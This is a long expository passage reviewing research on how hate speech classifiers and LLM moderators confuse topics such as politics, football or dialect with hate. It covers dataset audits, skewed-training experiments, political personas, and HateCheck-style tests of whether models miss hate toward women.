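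The way the sources were built probably explains part of the difference between groups. One of the five, ToxiGen, supplied about 40% of the test posts. It consists of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, all written by GPT-3, an early large language model. It would have added many harmless statements about minorities and few about politics. A researcher who trained only on the human-written posts might face different correlations.

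The students assigned each post to a single group. A post that insults a politician both as a woman and as a socialist had to go under either "women" or "politics", so the data can't show how often the two overlap. Wang and colleagues point out the same weakness in any scheme with mutually exclusive categories. Of the 135 datasets they reviewed, 24 use such a scheme.

Labelling posts by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models for some of it. Atil and colleagues labelled a further 287,000 posts automatically. Their best model for this task, a small one trained on the students' labels, picked the right group from 24 options for 76% of the test posts. GPT-4o, a general model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 75%. Its accuracy fell to 66% when it had only the eight broad categories to choose from, partly because it confused "ethnicity" and "other" with "no target".

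Language models can also check what a keyword means in context. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) compiled lists of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek, recording the groups each term demeans and its harmless and offensive meanings. A program finds the term, and a language model decides from the surrounding text which meaning applies. The Greek word for "sister", for instance, can also be a slur for gay men. Checking the context would remove some of the false matches that a plain dictionary produces. Liartis and colleagues also found that the labels in existing datasets did not always fit their definition of hate, so they had 1,600 posts relabelled as test data.

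Using a model to judge the hate itself is riskier. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models apply different thresholds for hatefulness to comments about different groups, with Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 varying the most. If a model supplies both the target and the hate label, an auditor can't tell whether a correlation between the two comes from the posts or from the model.

### How to audit a dataset

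Yu and colleagues recommend that dataset creators look for targets they did not intend to include and report what they find. The audits above suggest how a team could do this, for example after collecting posts to train a classifier for hate toward women.

The team first lists every target it meant to include, using the definition, the search terms and the annotators' instructions. If it adds a target later, as Bretschneider and Peters did with politicians, it should note this. Otherwise, the team can treat any target it discovers as one it had intended to include.

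Next, people need to read a random sample of the posts, including harmless ones and ones without any keyword. With 400 hateful and 400 harmless posts, the team can estimate a share of 10% in either set to within about three percentage points. For each post, the readers record every group it mentions and every group it attacks. They also need a way to mark targets that a post only implies, as annotators did for *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets. Vidgen and Derczynski note that abuse of a female politician may not refer to her gender, even if her gender is the reason for it.

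The categories should be narrow enough to answer the question. *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (2025) combines political ideology with sport in its most common target category, which has 29% of the labels, so nobody could use that category to find out whether politics is correlated with hate. The team in this example should also record whether a post opposes the left, separately from whether it attacks anyone. A post that only argues against a tax rise has no target, but the classifier might wrongly flag it.

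If the dataset is too large to read, the team can label the rest with a dictionary or a language model, after testing it on the posts people have read. The test has to cover hateful and harmless posts separately. For example, 20% of both kinds might be political, but a dictionary full of political insults might find 90% of the political posts among the hateful ones and only 50% among the harmless ones. The measured shares would then be 18% and 10%, suggesting a correlation between political content and hate that does not exist.

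The team then makes a table for each target it has found, like this invented one for opposition to the left:

| | Opposes the left | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful toward women | 120 | 280 |
| Not hateful toward women | 30 | 570 |

The rows should use the training labels, even those the team doubts, because the classifier will learn from them. In this table, 80% of the posts that oppose the left are hateful (120 of 150), compared with 33% of the others (280 of 850). An audit limited to hateful posts would have shown only that 30% of them oppose the left, which could also be true if there were no correlation.

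The smallest cell also matters, since 30 harmless posts that oppose the left are not many to train or test a model on. Separate tables for each search term and each source can show where the imbalance comes from. If most of the 120 posts came from one hashtag, for example, the team would know which part of its search had linked misogyny to politics.

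## Experiments that train classifiers on skewed data

A table like the one above can show that a dataset links misogyny with politics, but not whether a classifier trained on the dataset learns that link. To find out, researchers can train a classifier and test it on harmless posts that contain the suspected feature. They can also deliberately skew the training data and compare the resulting classifiers. The clearest result so far concerns football.

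### Football as a sign of sexism

In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer trained FastText, a simple classifier, on six datasets of abusive posts. F1 was generally higher on datasets where many of the abusive posts contained an abusive word, which makes sense because insults are easy to learn. Waseem and Hovy's tweets were an exception. Only 44% of their abusive tweets contained a word from a list of abusive terms, yet the classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 out of 100, compared with 71.8 on another dataset where the share was 51%.

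To explain the high score, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the tweets by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measure compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, abusive) = log₂ [ P(word and abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive)) ]

This equals log₂ [ P(abusive | word) / P(abusive) ]. In Waseem and Hovy's data, 35.3% of the tweets are abusive (sexist or racist). If 35.3% of the tweets containing a word are abusive, its PMI is 0. If 95% of them are, its PMI is log₂(0.95/0.353), or 1.43. A word that appears only in abusive tweets has the maximum PMI, 1.50.

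"Commentator" had the highest PMI and "football" the third highest. "Announcer" and "sport" were also in the top ten, because many of the tweets were about whether women should commentate on football. In another dataset, sampled almost at random from Twitter, the top ten consisted of swear words, insults and racial terms.

PMI doesn't account for how common a word is, so a word that occurs only once, in an abusive tweet, gets the maximum score. A high PMI therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the word. To test whether one did, Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read them and found that at most 5% were.

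They also measured how much the topic words had helped on the original tweets. From the 100 words with the highest PMI, they picked 25 that they thought had nothing to do with abuse. Removing them from the data lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and instead removing the 17 terms that Waseem and Hovy had searched for lowered it to 76.3, both large drops for such a small part of the vocabulary.

Even 74.7 may overstate how well the classifier detects abuse. Other topic words probably remained in the data, since the researchers looked only at the top 100. The classifier could also still benefit from the writing style of the two accounts that posted over 70% of the sexist tweets.

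Although both search terms are associated with hostility to feminism, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was correlated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. A classifier trained on these tweets could learn to flag the first term and treat the second as a sign that a tweet is harmless.

On the five other datasets, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets had an F1 of only 53.0 to 61.7. One trained on the nearly random Twitter sample scored 84.7 on comments from Wikipedia, close to its 87.3 on its own data. But part of the drop could come from different definitions, since Waseem and Hovy labelled sexism and racism, while the Wikipedia dataset covers abusive comments in general. The football test is better evidence of substitution because it used posts that people had checked and found harmless.

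### A partial reproduction

The six datasets came from different platforms, so the effects of platform and sampling method were hard to separate. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied the same two sampling methods to comments from Wikipedia talk pages and to comments from Civil Comments, a platform for news sites. They drew some samples at random and others by searching for topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". Each sample had 20,000 posts.

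| Source | Sampling | Share abusive | F1 on abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" only | 13.6% | 38.9 |

Classifiers scored lower on the samples drawn by topic than on the random samples, as Wiegand and colleagues had found for most such datasets. Razo and Kübler describe the difference as about 1%, but that figure fits their results for harmless posts. On abusive posts, the gap is 14 points for Wikipedia and 5 for Civil Comments. The Wikipedia gap may be partly due to the topic sample's smaller share of abusive posts, which gives a classifier fewer examples to learn from. Razo and Kübler's main conclusion, that the source of the posts matters more than the sampling method, still holds, since scores on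 the two random samples differ by 32 points.

This was only a partial reproduction. Razo and Kübler did not use Waseem and Hovy's tweets, remove any topic words or test their classifiers on harmless posts about a topic. Their results therefore neither support nor weaken the finding about football.

Every post in the "Trump" sample contains the word "Trump", so the word cannot help a classifier separate abusive posts from harmless ones. A search term can become a shortcut when a dataset combines posts found in several ways and one search returns a larger share of abuse than the others. Waseem and Hovy's 17 search terms created this situation.

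Razo and Kübler also questioned the list of abusive words that had made Waseem and Hovy's data look unusual. In their random Wikipedia sample, 91% of the abusive comments contained a word from the list, but so did 77% of the harmless ones. A list this broad is a poor measure of how openly abusive a dataset is, though the football test does not depend on the list.

### Dialect

Dialect, like topic, can be correlated with a label. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained logistic regressions on five Twitter datasets and applied the classifiers to tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. The training datasets included Waseem and Hovy's and a later one that Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label.

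Davidson and colleagues drew their tweets from a collection in which other researchers had matched tweet locations with census data and worked out which words were typical of which population. They selected 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was strongly associated with Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by users whose language was associated with white ones. They called these tweets "black-aligned" and "white-aligned" because a user's language does not establish their race.

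The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data labelled 8.3% of the black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 4.8% of the white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged fewer tweets, but the ratio was larger, at 2.3% to 1.2%. Davidson and colleagues had no reason to expect more sexism in one group of tweets than in the other.

However, nobody had labelled these tweets for sexism, so the rates include both correct and incorrect flags. To compare more similar tweets, the researchers looked at those containing "bitch", which people use both casually and abusively. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data flagged 96.3% of the black-aligned tweets with the word and 94.4% of the white-aligned ones, so most of the gap disappeared.

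The word appeared in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. Multiplying these shares by the flagging rates gives 1.6% and 0.5%, a difference of about 1.2 percentage points before rounding. One word could therefore account for about a third of the overall 3.5-point gap. Davidson and colleagues did not identify the features behind the rest. The experiment shows that these classifiers flag one dialect more often, and it suggests, but does not prove, that many of the additional flags are wrong.

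The same figures provide a rough baseline for the football test. A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets flagged 5% to 8% of general tweets as sexist and well under 1% as racist, whereas Wiegand and colleagues' classifier flagged 70% of tweets about sport. The classifiers were of different types, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Why poor transfer between groups is weak evidence

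If a classifier for hate toward women fails on hate toward Muslims, it might seem to have learned something other than hate. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, measured how well classifiers trained on hate toward one group detect hate toward others. They took posts from four datasets that recorded the target and built a collection for each of ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, and white people. In each collection, 30% of the posts were hateful. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one collection at a time and tested it on all ten.

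F1 was often above 70 when the model was tested on the group it was trained on, and below 40 when tested on another. Transfer was especially poor from hate about race or religion to hate about gender and sexuality. It was better between race and religion, perhaps because attacks on Jews or Muslims often involve both.

These results are compatible with good divergent validity. A perfect classifier for hate toward women would flag nothing on a test set where all the hate is aimed at Muslim men, so its recall there would be zero. Poor transfer would be a problem, though, for a product sold as a general hate detector.

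The vocabulary of hate also differs between groups. Yoder and colleagues found that "oven" and "gas" were among the most distinctive words in hate toward Jews, and "terrorist" and "bomb" in hate toward Muslims and Arabs. A classifier could learn real signs of antisemitism from words like "oven" and "gas" and still fail to recognise hate toward other groups.

For women, the list included "feminist", "feminism" and "sexist" along with several slurs. A classifier that gives weight to "feminism" might flag harmless discussions of it. But Yoder and colleagues compared hate toward women with hate toward other groups, so their list cannot show whether these words are more common in hateful posts about women than in harmless ones. A better test would give the classifier harmless posts that mention feminism, as in the football example. Political groups were not among the ten, because the datasets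 had too few hateful posts about them.

### Replacing harmless tweets with political ones

Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, varied the political leaning of a training set. They started with 15,567 German tweets that annotators had labelled for two public competitions. They kept the 5,147 offensive tweets and replaced the 10,420 harmless ones with tweets from left-wing users, right-wing users or a politically neutral sample.

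For the political tweets, the researchers chose seven accounts on each side, including those of politicians, youth organisations, extremist groups and partisan news sites. They looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven, then collected tweets from these users and from other accounts these users often retweeted. The neutral tweets came from Twitter's general stream.

The researchers also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to give each new set the same mix of topics as the original harmless tweets. Otherwise, the classifiers could have differed because of subject alone, for example if left-wing users had tweeted mostly about rent and right-wing users mostly about immigration. With topics matched, differences between the classifiers depend more on political stance and wording.

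For each political orientation, Wich and colleagues drew ten training sets, trained a small neural network three times on each, and tested it on held-out data. With all the harmless tweets replaced, average F1 was 84.8 for the neutral sets, 83.1 for the left-wing sets and 78.7 for the right-wing sets. The right-wing classifiers already did worse than the others with a third of the harmless tweets replaced. The left-wing classifiers differed significantly from the neutral ones only at full replacement.

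These scores are hard to interpret because Wich and colleagues tested each classifier on harmless tweets of the same political kind as those in its training set. They think it possible that most of the offensive tweets were right-wing. If so, the offensive tweets would be harder to tell apart from harmless right-wing tweets, and F1 would fall. Wich and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a right-wing skew does more damage than a left-wing one.

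Another weakness is that nobody read the new tweets to check that they were harmless. Wich and colleagues assumed that the tweets were acceptable within the political networks they came from, because otherwise members would have reported them and Twitter would have deleted them. Any offensive tweets among them entered the training data as harmless, and a classifier that correctly flagged such a tweet in testing was marked wrong. If the right-wing sample contained more offensive tweets, this alone could lower the F1 of the classifier trained on it.

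F1 also rose for all three orientations as the researchers replaced more of the original tweets. Wich and colleagues explain that the new harmless tweets resembled the offensive ones less than the original harmless tweets had. The new tweets also came from a later period. The classifiers could therefore score higher partly by recognising which collection a tweet came from rather than whether it was offensive.

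### What the classifiers did with a tweet about Merkel

The individual predictions are more relevant to the concern about political speech. In one test tweet, a user wrote that if the people could elect the chancellor directly, Angela Merkel would have been history long ago. Annotators had labelled the tweet harmless. The left-wing classifier gave it an offensiveness score of 0.96, the neutral one 0.35 and the right-wing one 0.10, so only the left-wing classifier flagged it at the threshold of 0.5.

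Wich and colleagues used a word attribution method called SHAP to see which words were responsible. Word attribution divides a classifier's score for a post among its words. SHAP estimates how much each word moves the score up or down from the classifier's average score on a set of reference posts, in this case 1,000 tweets from the original data. Since a word's effect can depend on the words around it, SHAP averages the effect over many combinations of the other words. The average score on the reference posts and the values for all the words add up to the post's score.

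| | Left-wing classifier | Neutral classifier | Right-wing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the tweet | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| "Volk" (people) | +0.14 | +0.34 | +0.05 |
| "Merkel" | +0.31 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| "Kanzler" (chancellor) | +0.08 | no increase | no increase |

"Merkel" raised the left-wing classifier's score almost twice as much as the neutral one's. "Kanzler" did not appear in the harmless tweets from left-wing users, so the left-wing classifier's training data contained it only in offensive tweets. "Volk" and "Merkel" were relatively common in the harmless tweets from right-wing users, and they barely affected the right-wing classifier. This fits the mechanism described earlier, in which a classifier learns to flag political material missing from its harmless training examples.

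However, the attributions don't explain everything. "Volk" had a much larger effect on the neutral classifier than on the left-wing one, although the neutral classifier got the tweet right. In the neutral classifier, "Volk" and "Merkel" together added 0.50, more than its final score of 0.35, so other words must have lowered the score. In the left-wing classifier, the three words accounted for 0.53 of the 0.96 score, and the rest came from the average score and the other words.

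The second tweet that Wich and colleagues examined shows the opposite error. It mocked "Gutmenschen", a term for do-gooders that mostly right-wing people use to vilify their opponents, and annotators had labelled it offensive. The left-wing and neutral classifiers narrowly flagged it, with scores of 0.54 and 0.53, but the right-wing one gave it only 0.09. The word added 0.45 to the left-wing classifier's score, 0.36 to the neutral one's and 0.09 to the right-wing one's. It was somewhat more common in the right-wing data (54 occurrences) than in the left-wing (38) or neutral data (39), but this difference seems small for such a large gap.

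The researchers picked both tweets at random from those that one of the political classifiers had misclassified. The tweets show that such errors occur, but not how often. To measure how often they occur, Wich and colleagues would have needed to report how many harmless tweets in each political category each classifier flagged.

The experiment also simulated a skew more extreme than most real ones, because all the harmless tweets came from one side. And the classifiers were meant to detect offensive language in general, so the results do not directly concern hate toward women. A team could adapt the design by keeping the sexist posts fixed, varying how many of the harmless posts oppose the left, and testing every classifier on the same labelled posts.

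### Political text before any labels

Politics can also influence a classifier before it sees any labelled posts. Most modern classifiers start from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text, a stage called pretraining. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether the political leaning of that text matters. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums, using one collection for each version of the model. They removed posts flagged by a hate speech classifier so that the models would learn from political text with little open hate.

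To check whether this changed the models, the researchers used the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores respondents from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social axis. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were smaller.

Feng and colleagues then trained all the models on the same labelled posts, which came from the collection that Yoder and colleagues had assembled. Overall F1 hardly differed, ranging from 80.2 for the model with right-leaning Reddit posts to 81.8 for the one with left-leaning Reddit posts. RoBERTa without any additional political text scored 81.2. The scores for individual target groups were also close:

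| Target of the hate | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning models did better on hate toward Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also report that right-leaning models tended to do better on hate toward men and white people. Both right-leaning models led slightly on hate toward white people. On hate toward men, the model trained on right-leaning news scored highest, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored lowest. Scores on hate toward women differed by at most 1.4 points.

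These differences in accuracy between groups do not show that any of the models detected politics instead of hate. Feng and colleagues did not report how often their hate speech classifiers flagged harmless posts from the left or the right. The more than 76,000 labelled posts may have overridden most of what the models had learned from the political text.

### Giving an LLM classifier a political persona

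The classifiers above are all small by current standards and learned from labelled posts, so the results on football and Merkel do not carry over directly to LLM classifiers. Researchers have changed the political leaning of an LLM's answers through the prompt rather than the training data, by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person.

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) started with a public collection of 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. They had each model take the Political Compass Test in the role of these personas and selected 400 personas per model with extreme positions. They then had the models classify posts in these roles.

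On 10,000 posts about identity groups such as women and Muslims, the personas made almost no difference to accuracy. Qwen2.5 32B was 80.8% accurate without a persona and 81.3% accurate on average with one. Overall accuracy can hide changes in what a model flags. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of the posts with a persona on the libertarian left and 31.5% with one on the authoritarian right. With the libertarian-left persona, it caught more of the hate but also wrongly flagged more posts, so accuracy stayed nearly the same.

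The effect was larger on 688 Reddit posts that annotators had labelled as hateful toward political groups. The table gives the share of these posts that each model flagged:

| Model | Target of the hate | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Left-wingers | 48.4% | 35.1% |
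| Qwen2.5 32B | Right-wingers | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The smallest model flagged more posts with a left-wing persona than with a right-wing one, regardless of the target. With the two larger models, personas flagged more of the attacks on their own side than opposing personas did. Civelli and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios. For attacks on left-wingers, the odds that Llama 3.1 70B flagged a post were 1.58 (0.612/0.388) with a left-wing persona and 0.71 (0.414/0.586) with a right-wing one, an odds ratio of about 2.2. For attacks on right-wingers, the odds ratio was 0.54, meaning the odds were lower with a left-wing persona.

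The personas also disagreed much more about political posts. With Llama 3.1 70B, at least one persona gave a different label from the others on 96% of the political posts, compared with 42% of the posts about identity groups.

This is good evidence that a political instruction can change how an LLM classifier treats attacks on political groups. But annotators had labelled all 688 posts as hateful, so the experiment could measure how many hateful posts the models missed, but not whether a persona makes a model flag harmless political opinions. The personas were also deliberately extreme, and a platform would have little reason to put one in its moderation prompt.

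The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers, which makes the effect of a persona hard to isolate. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, therefore varied both the wording and the persona. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was tested under six conditions: no persona, a centrist persona and one persona for each corner of the political compass. For each model and condition, they sampled 300 combinations of persona wording, instructions, context and target group. The test set had 13,320 posts, half of them hateful, spread evenly over ten target groups.

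The persona's political position, the persona's wording and the context each shifted the average probability that a model assigned to "hate", with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the wording of the instructions, the standard deviation was 0.06 to 0.10 in seven of the models and 0.22 in the smallest, so rephrasing the task could move the scores about as much as changing the persona's politics. None of the ten target groups was political, which may be why the personas mattered less here than with the 688 political posts.

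Even without a persona, the models were poor at detecting hate toward women. Debevc and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The eight models averaged 0.57 on hate toward women, the lowest of the ten groups, and 0.69 on hate toward LGBTQ+ people. At 0.57, a model's scores have little to do with the human labels, whether or not politics is the reason. Much stronger models are now available, so this figure is little evidence of how well the best current LLM classifiers perform.

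Without a persona, the larger models tended to give left-wing and libertarian answers on the Political Compass Test. This does not show that they flag opposition to the left as hate, because personas could move the same models' test results by several points on the 20-point scale but changed their hate scores only modestly.

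## Tests with sentences that differ in one respect

Real posts differ in many ways at once. If a classifier flags a tweet about Merkel but not one about the weather, the cause could be the topic, the tone or a single word. Researchers can narrow this down by writing sentences that differ in only one element and checking whether the label changes. A hate speech classifier should flag "I hate immigrants" but not "I love immigrants". If it flags both, it is responding to something the two sentences share, most likely the word "immigrants".

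### HateCheck

This pair comes from *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of 3,728 short test sentences by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and chose 29 functions, or things a classifier should be able to do. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults, and the other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Most sentences come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, which the researchers filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

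They then tested two commercial services and two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. They had trained each version on a different collection of tweets. The table shows the share of sentences that three of these four classifiers labelled correctly.

| Type of sentence | Correct label | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
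| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Praise of a group | Not hateful | 21.7% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group | Not hateful | 35.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% |

The first BERT model flagged 79% of the neutral sentences, such as "We are a group of immigrants". It was largely detecting the mention of a group, which is a clear failure of divergent validity. The two BERT models have the same design, so the difference in their results probably comes from their training data. The second commercial service did well on harmless sentences only because it flagged very few sentences of any kind, including just 9% of the hateful ones.

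Politics appears only in the category of abuse aimed at unprotected groups, in sentences such as "Death to all capitalists". Röttger and colleagues define hate as abuse of people for belonging to a protected group, and their list of protected groups does not include political ones. A classifier that labels such a sentence hateful is therefore wrong under their definition, though the sentence is abusive. The category also includes abuse of artists, and none of its sentences merely states a political opinion, so the results provide little evidence about the censorship of political views.

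The first BERT model was right on only 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. About 77% of these sentences are hateful, so a program that flagged all of them would have beaten even the higher figures.

Passing HateCheck is weaker evidence than failing it because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences average nine words, and *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) criticises them as generic and simpler than real posts.

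### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song used HateCheck in September 2026 to test whether LLM classifiers still treat hate toward women differently. They took the 421 templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 of which are hateful. For each hateful template, they gave a model 1 if it missed the version about women and 0 if it didn't, then subtracted the share of the other six versions that it missed.

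Suppose a model misses "I really can't stand women like you" but flags the same sentence about each of the six other groups. That template scores 1 for women. If the model also missed the version about Muslims, the score would be 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If it missed only the version about Muslims, the score would be −0.17. The excess error for women is the average score over all 325 templates. Since every group gets the same sentences, a group cannot look worse because its sentences were harder.

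| Model | Excess misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Hateful templates where the label depends on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

All four models had high enough balanced accuracy to pass an ordinary validation. Yet Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful statements about women, compared with 1% to 2% of the same statements about other groups. MiniMax had almost no gap, which suggests that the problem is avoidable.

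The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every template as independent. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses for women were on misspelled sentences, many of which are variants of other sentences in the set, and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its variant together (a correlation of 0.55).

Comparing sentences that differed only in the group named removed most of the apparent gaps in false positives. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the shared templates, the excess was 3.6 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. By contrast, when *Lost in Moderation* (2025) swapped group names in tests of commercial services, the scores of harmless sentences changed more than those of hateful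 ones.

### What a model's stated reasons can show

Wang and Song also asked each model for a short explanation. Hy4 labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" harmless and described it as "strong personal dislike". It flagged the same sentence about trans people, citing disdain for them "as a group". The researchers searched the explanations for similar word patterns. They looked at 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but flagged versions about other groups. In 22 of them, Hy4 described the statement about women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited a protected group when explaining its label for at least one other version. DeepSeek showed the same contrast in 9 of 16 templates.

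Part of this contrast comes from the comparison itself, because each explanation has to justify the label the model has already given, whether hateful or harmless. The word patterns may also exaggerate the contrast, since they count "toward a woman" as a sign of a personal reading but not "toward a Muslim".

A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its label. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model that answered in that order produced the label first. Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons as the criteria a model gives for its decisions, without assuming that they describe how the model made those decisions.

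Changing the sentence can test a stated reason. If the words "like you" led Hy4 to classify a sentence as an attack on one person, it should flag hateful sentences about women in general. But it also missed "Women are just so sickening", which doesn't single out anyone, so the personal reading can't fully explain the misses.

Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants more often than the same statements about other groups, by 2.9 points. For example, one sentence claimed that the country would be ruined if more immigrants entered government, and Hy4 labelled it harmless, describing it as an acceptable political opinion about immigration. This is the reverse of the leading example, in which politics is mistaken for hate. Wang and Song do not report how many of Hy4's misses had a political reason. In 9 of the 15 templates they examined for immigrants, the word patterns again matched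 a denial or a personal reading.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

The original prompt told the models to look for hate speech but did not define it. Wang and Song repeated the test on the shared templates with HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant, and both gaps remained clearly above zero.

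The definition did not close the gap, but it may have narrowed it. The interval for Hy4's change runs from a drop of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.5, and DeepSeek's is similar, so Wang and Song go slightly too far in concluding that the definition left the gap unchanged.

The definition had a clearer effect on the results for immigrants, where Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, though Röttger and colleagues meant national origin to cover immigrants. Hy4 missed 13 statements it had flagged before, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. A definition can therefore create a gap if a model applies it more literally than its writers intended.

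### Equal treatment of groups is not divergent validity

A classifier can treat every group alike, a property called measurement invariance, and still detect politics instead of hate. Conversely, a classifier can treat groups unevenly, for example by missing a tenth of the hate toward women, and still flag only hateful posts.

Hy4's gap is a failure of invariance. Wang and Song interpret it as a shift in the construct, meaning that the model applies a different concept of hate when the target is women. Alternatively, the model could apply the same concept but flag posts about women only when the language is stronger. Many of the missed statements express dislike or disdain, which fits this explanation. However, DeepSeek and GLM both missed "I really am just going to murder that woman" while flagging the same threat against a trans person, so mild wording does not explain every miss.

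All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, when about three would be expected by chance. In 24 of the 26, the models flagged abuse of an individual or an unprotected group, such as "You are human garbage", as hate speech. The models were detecting abuse in general, which is broader than hate speech as HateCheck defines it.

The models had no definition to go by in this part of the test, and many people would call such sentences hateful. The later trial with a definition covered only sentences that name one of the seven groups, so it can't show whether a definition would correct this error.

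### Removing the sexism and keeping the topic

A test can also remove the hate instead of swapping the group. For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make minimal edits to sexist messages so that they were no longer sexist. For instance, "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become "Women are usually not as tall as men". A classifier that responds to the topic of women, or to comparisons between the sexes, would flag both sentences.

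The researchers had crowdworkers relabel a sample of tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and a later extension by Jha and Mamidi, then trained classifiers on the tweets. A logistic regression had an F1 of about 90 on the original tweets. When the edited messages replaced the non-sexist tweets in the test set, its F1 fell below 70. Half the test messages were sexist, so random guessing would have given an F1 of about 50.

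A much simpler program, which flags any message with a gendered word such as "mother" or "waitress", had an F1 of 73 on the tweets with their earlier labels. A model could therefore get much of the original score by detecting only that a tweet was about men or women, not that it was sexist.

Relabelling didn't remove every shortcut either. In Waseem and Hovy's classifier, the letters "kat", from the name of the cooking show contestant, counted toward sexism. After the crowdworkers judged many attacks on her to be toxic but not sexist, "kat" became one of the strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist, so her name still influenced the classification.

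Samory and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism and related attitudes. Crowdworkers agreed with the intended label for 97% of the statements, but the best classifier trained on other material had an F1 of only 63. Training on the questionnaires raised the best score to 72, so the unfamiliar style of the statements explains only some of the classifiers' errors.

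The codebook that Samory and colleagues drew from the questionnaires has a category for denying inequality and rejecting feminism, which includes the complaint that women seek hiring policies that favour them over men. Under this codebook, some opposition to left-wing policy is sexist, and a classifier is correct to flag it. HateCheck's definition requires abuse, so the same complaint would not count as hate. A team has to choose a definition before it can test whether a classifier confuses politics with hate toward women.

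### Changing the political group or the speaker

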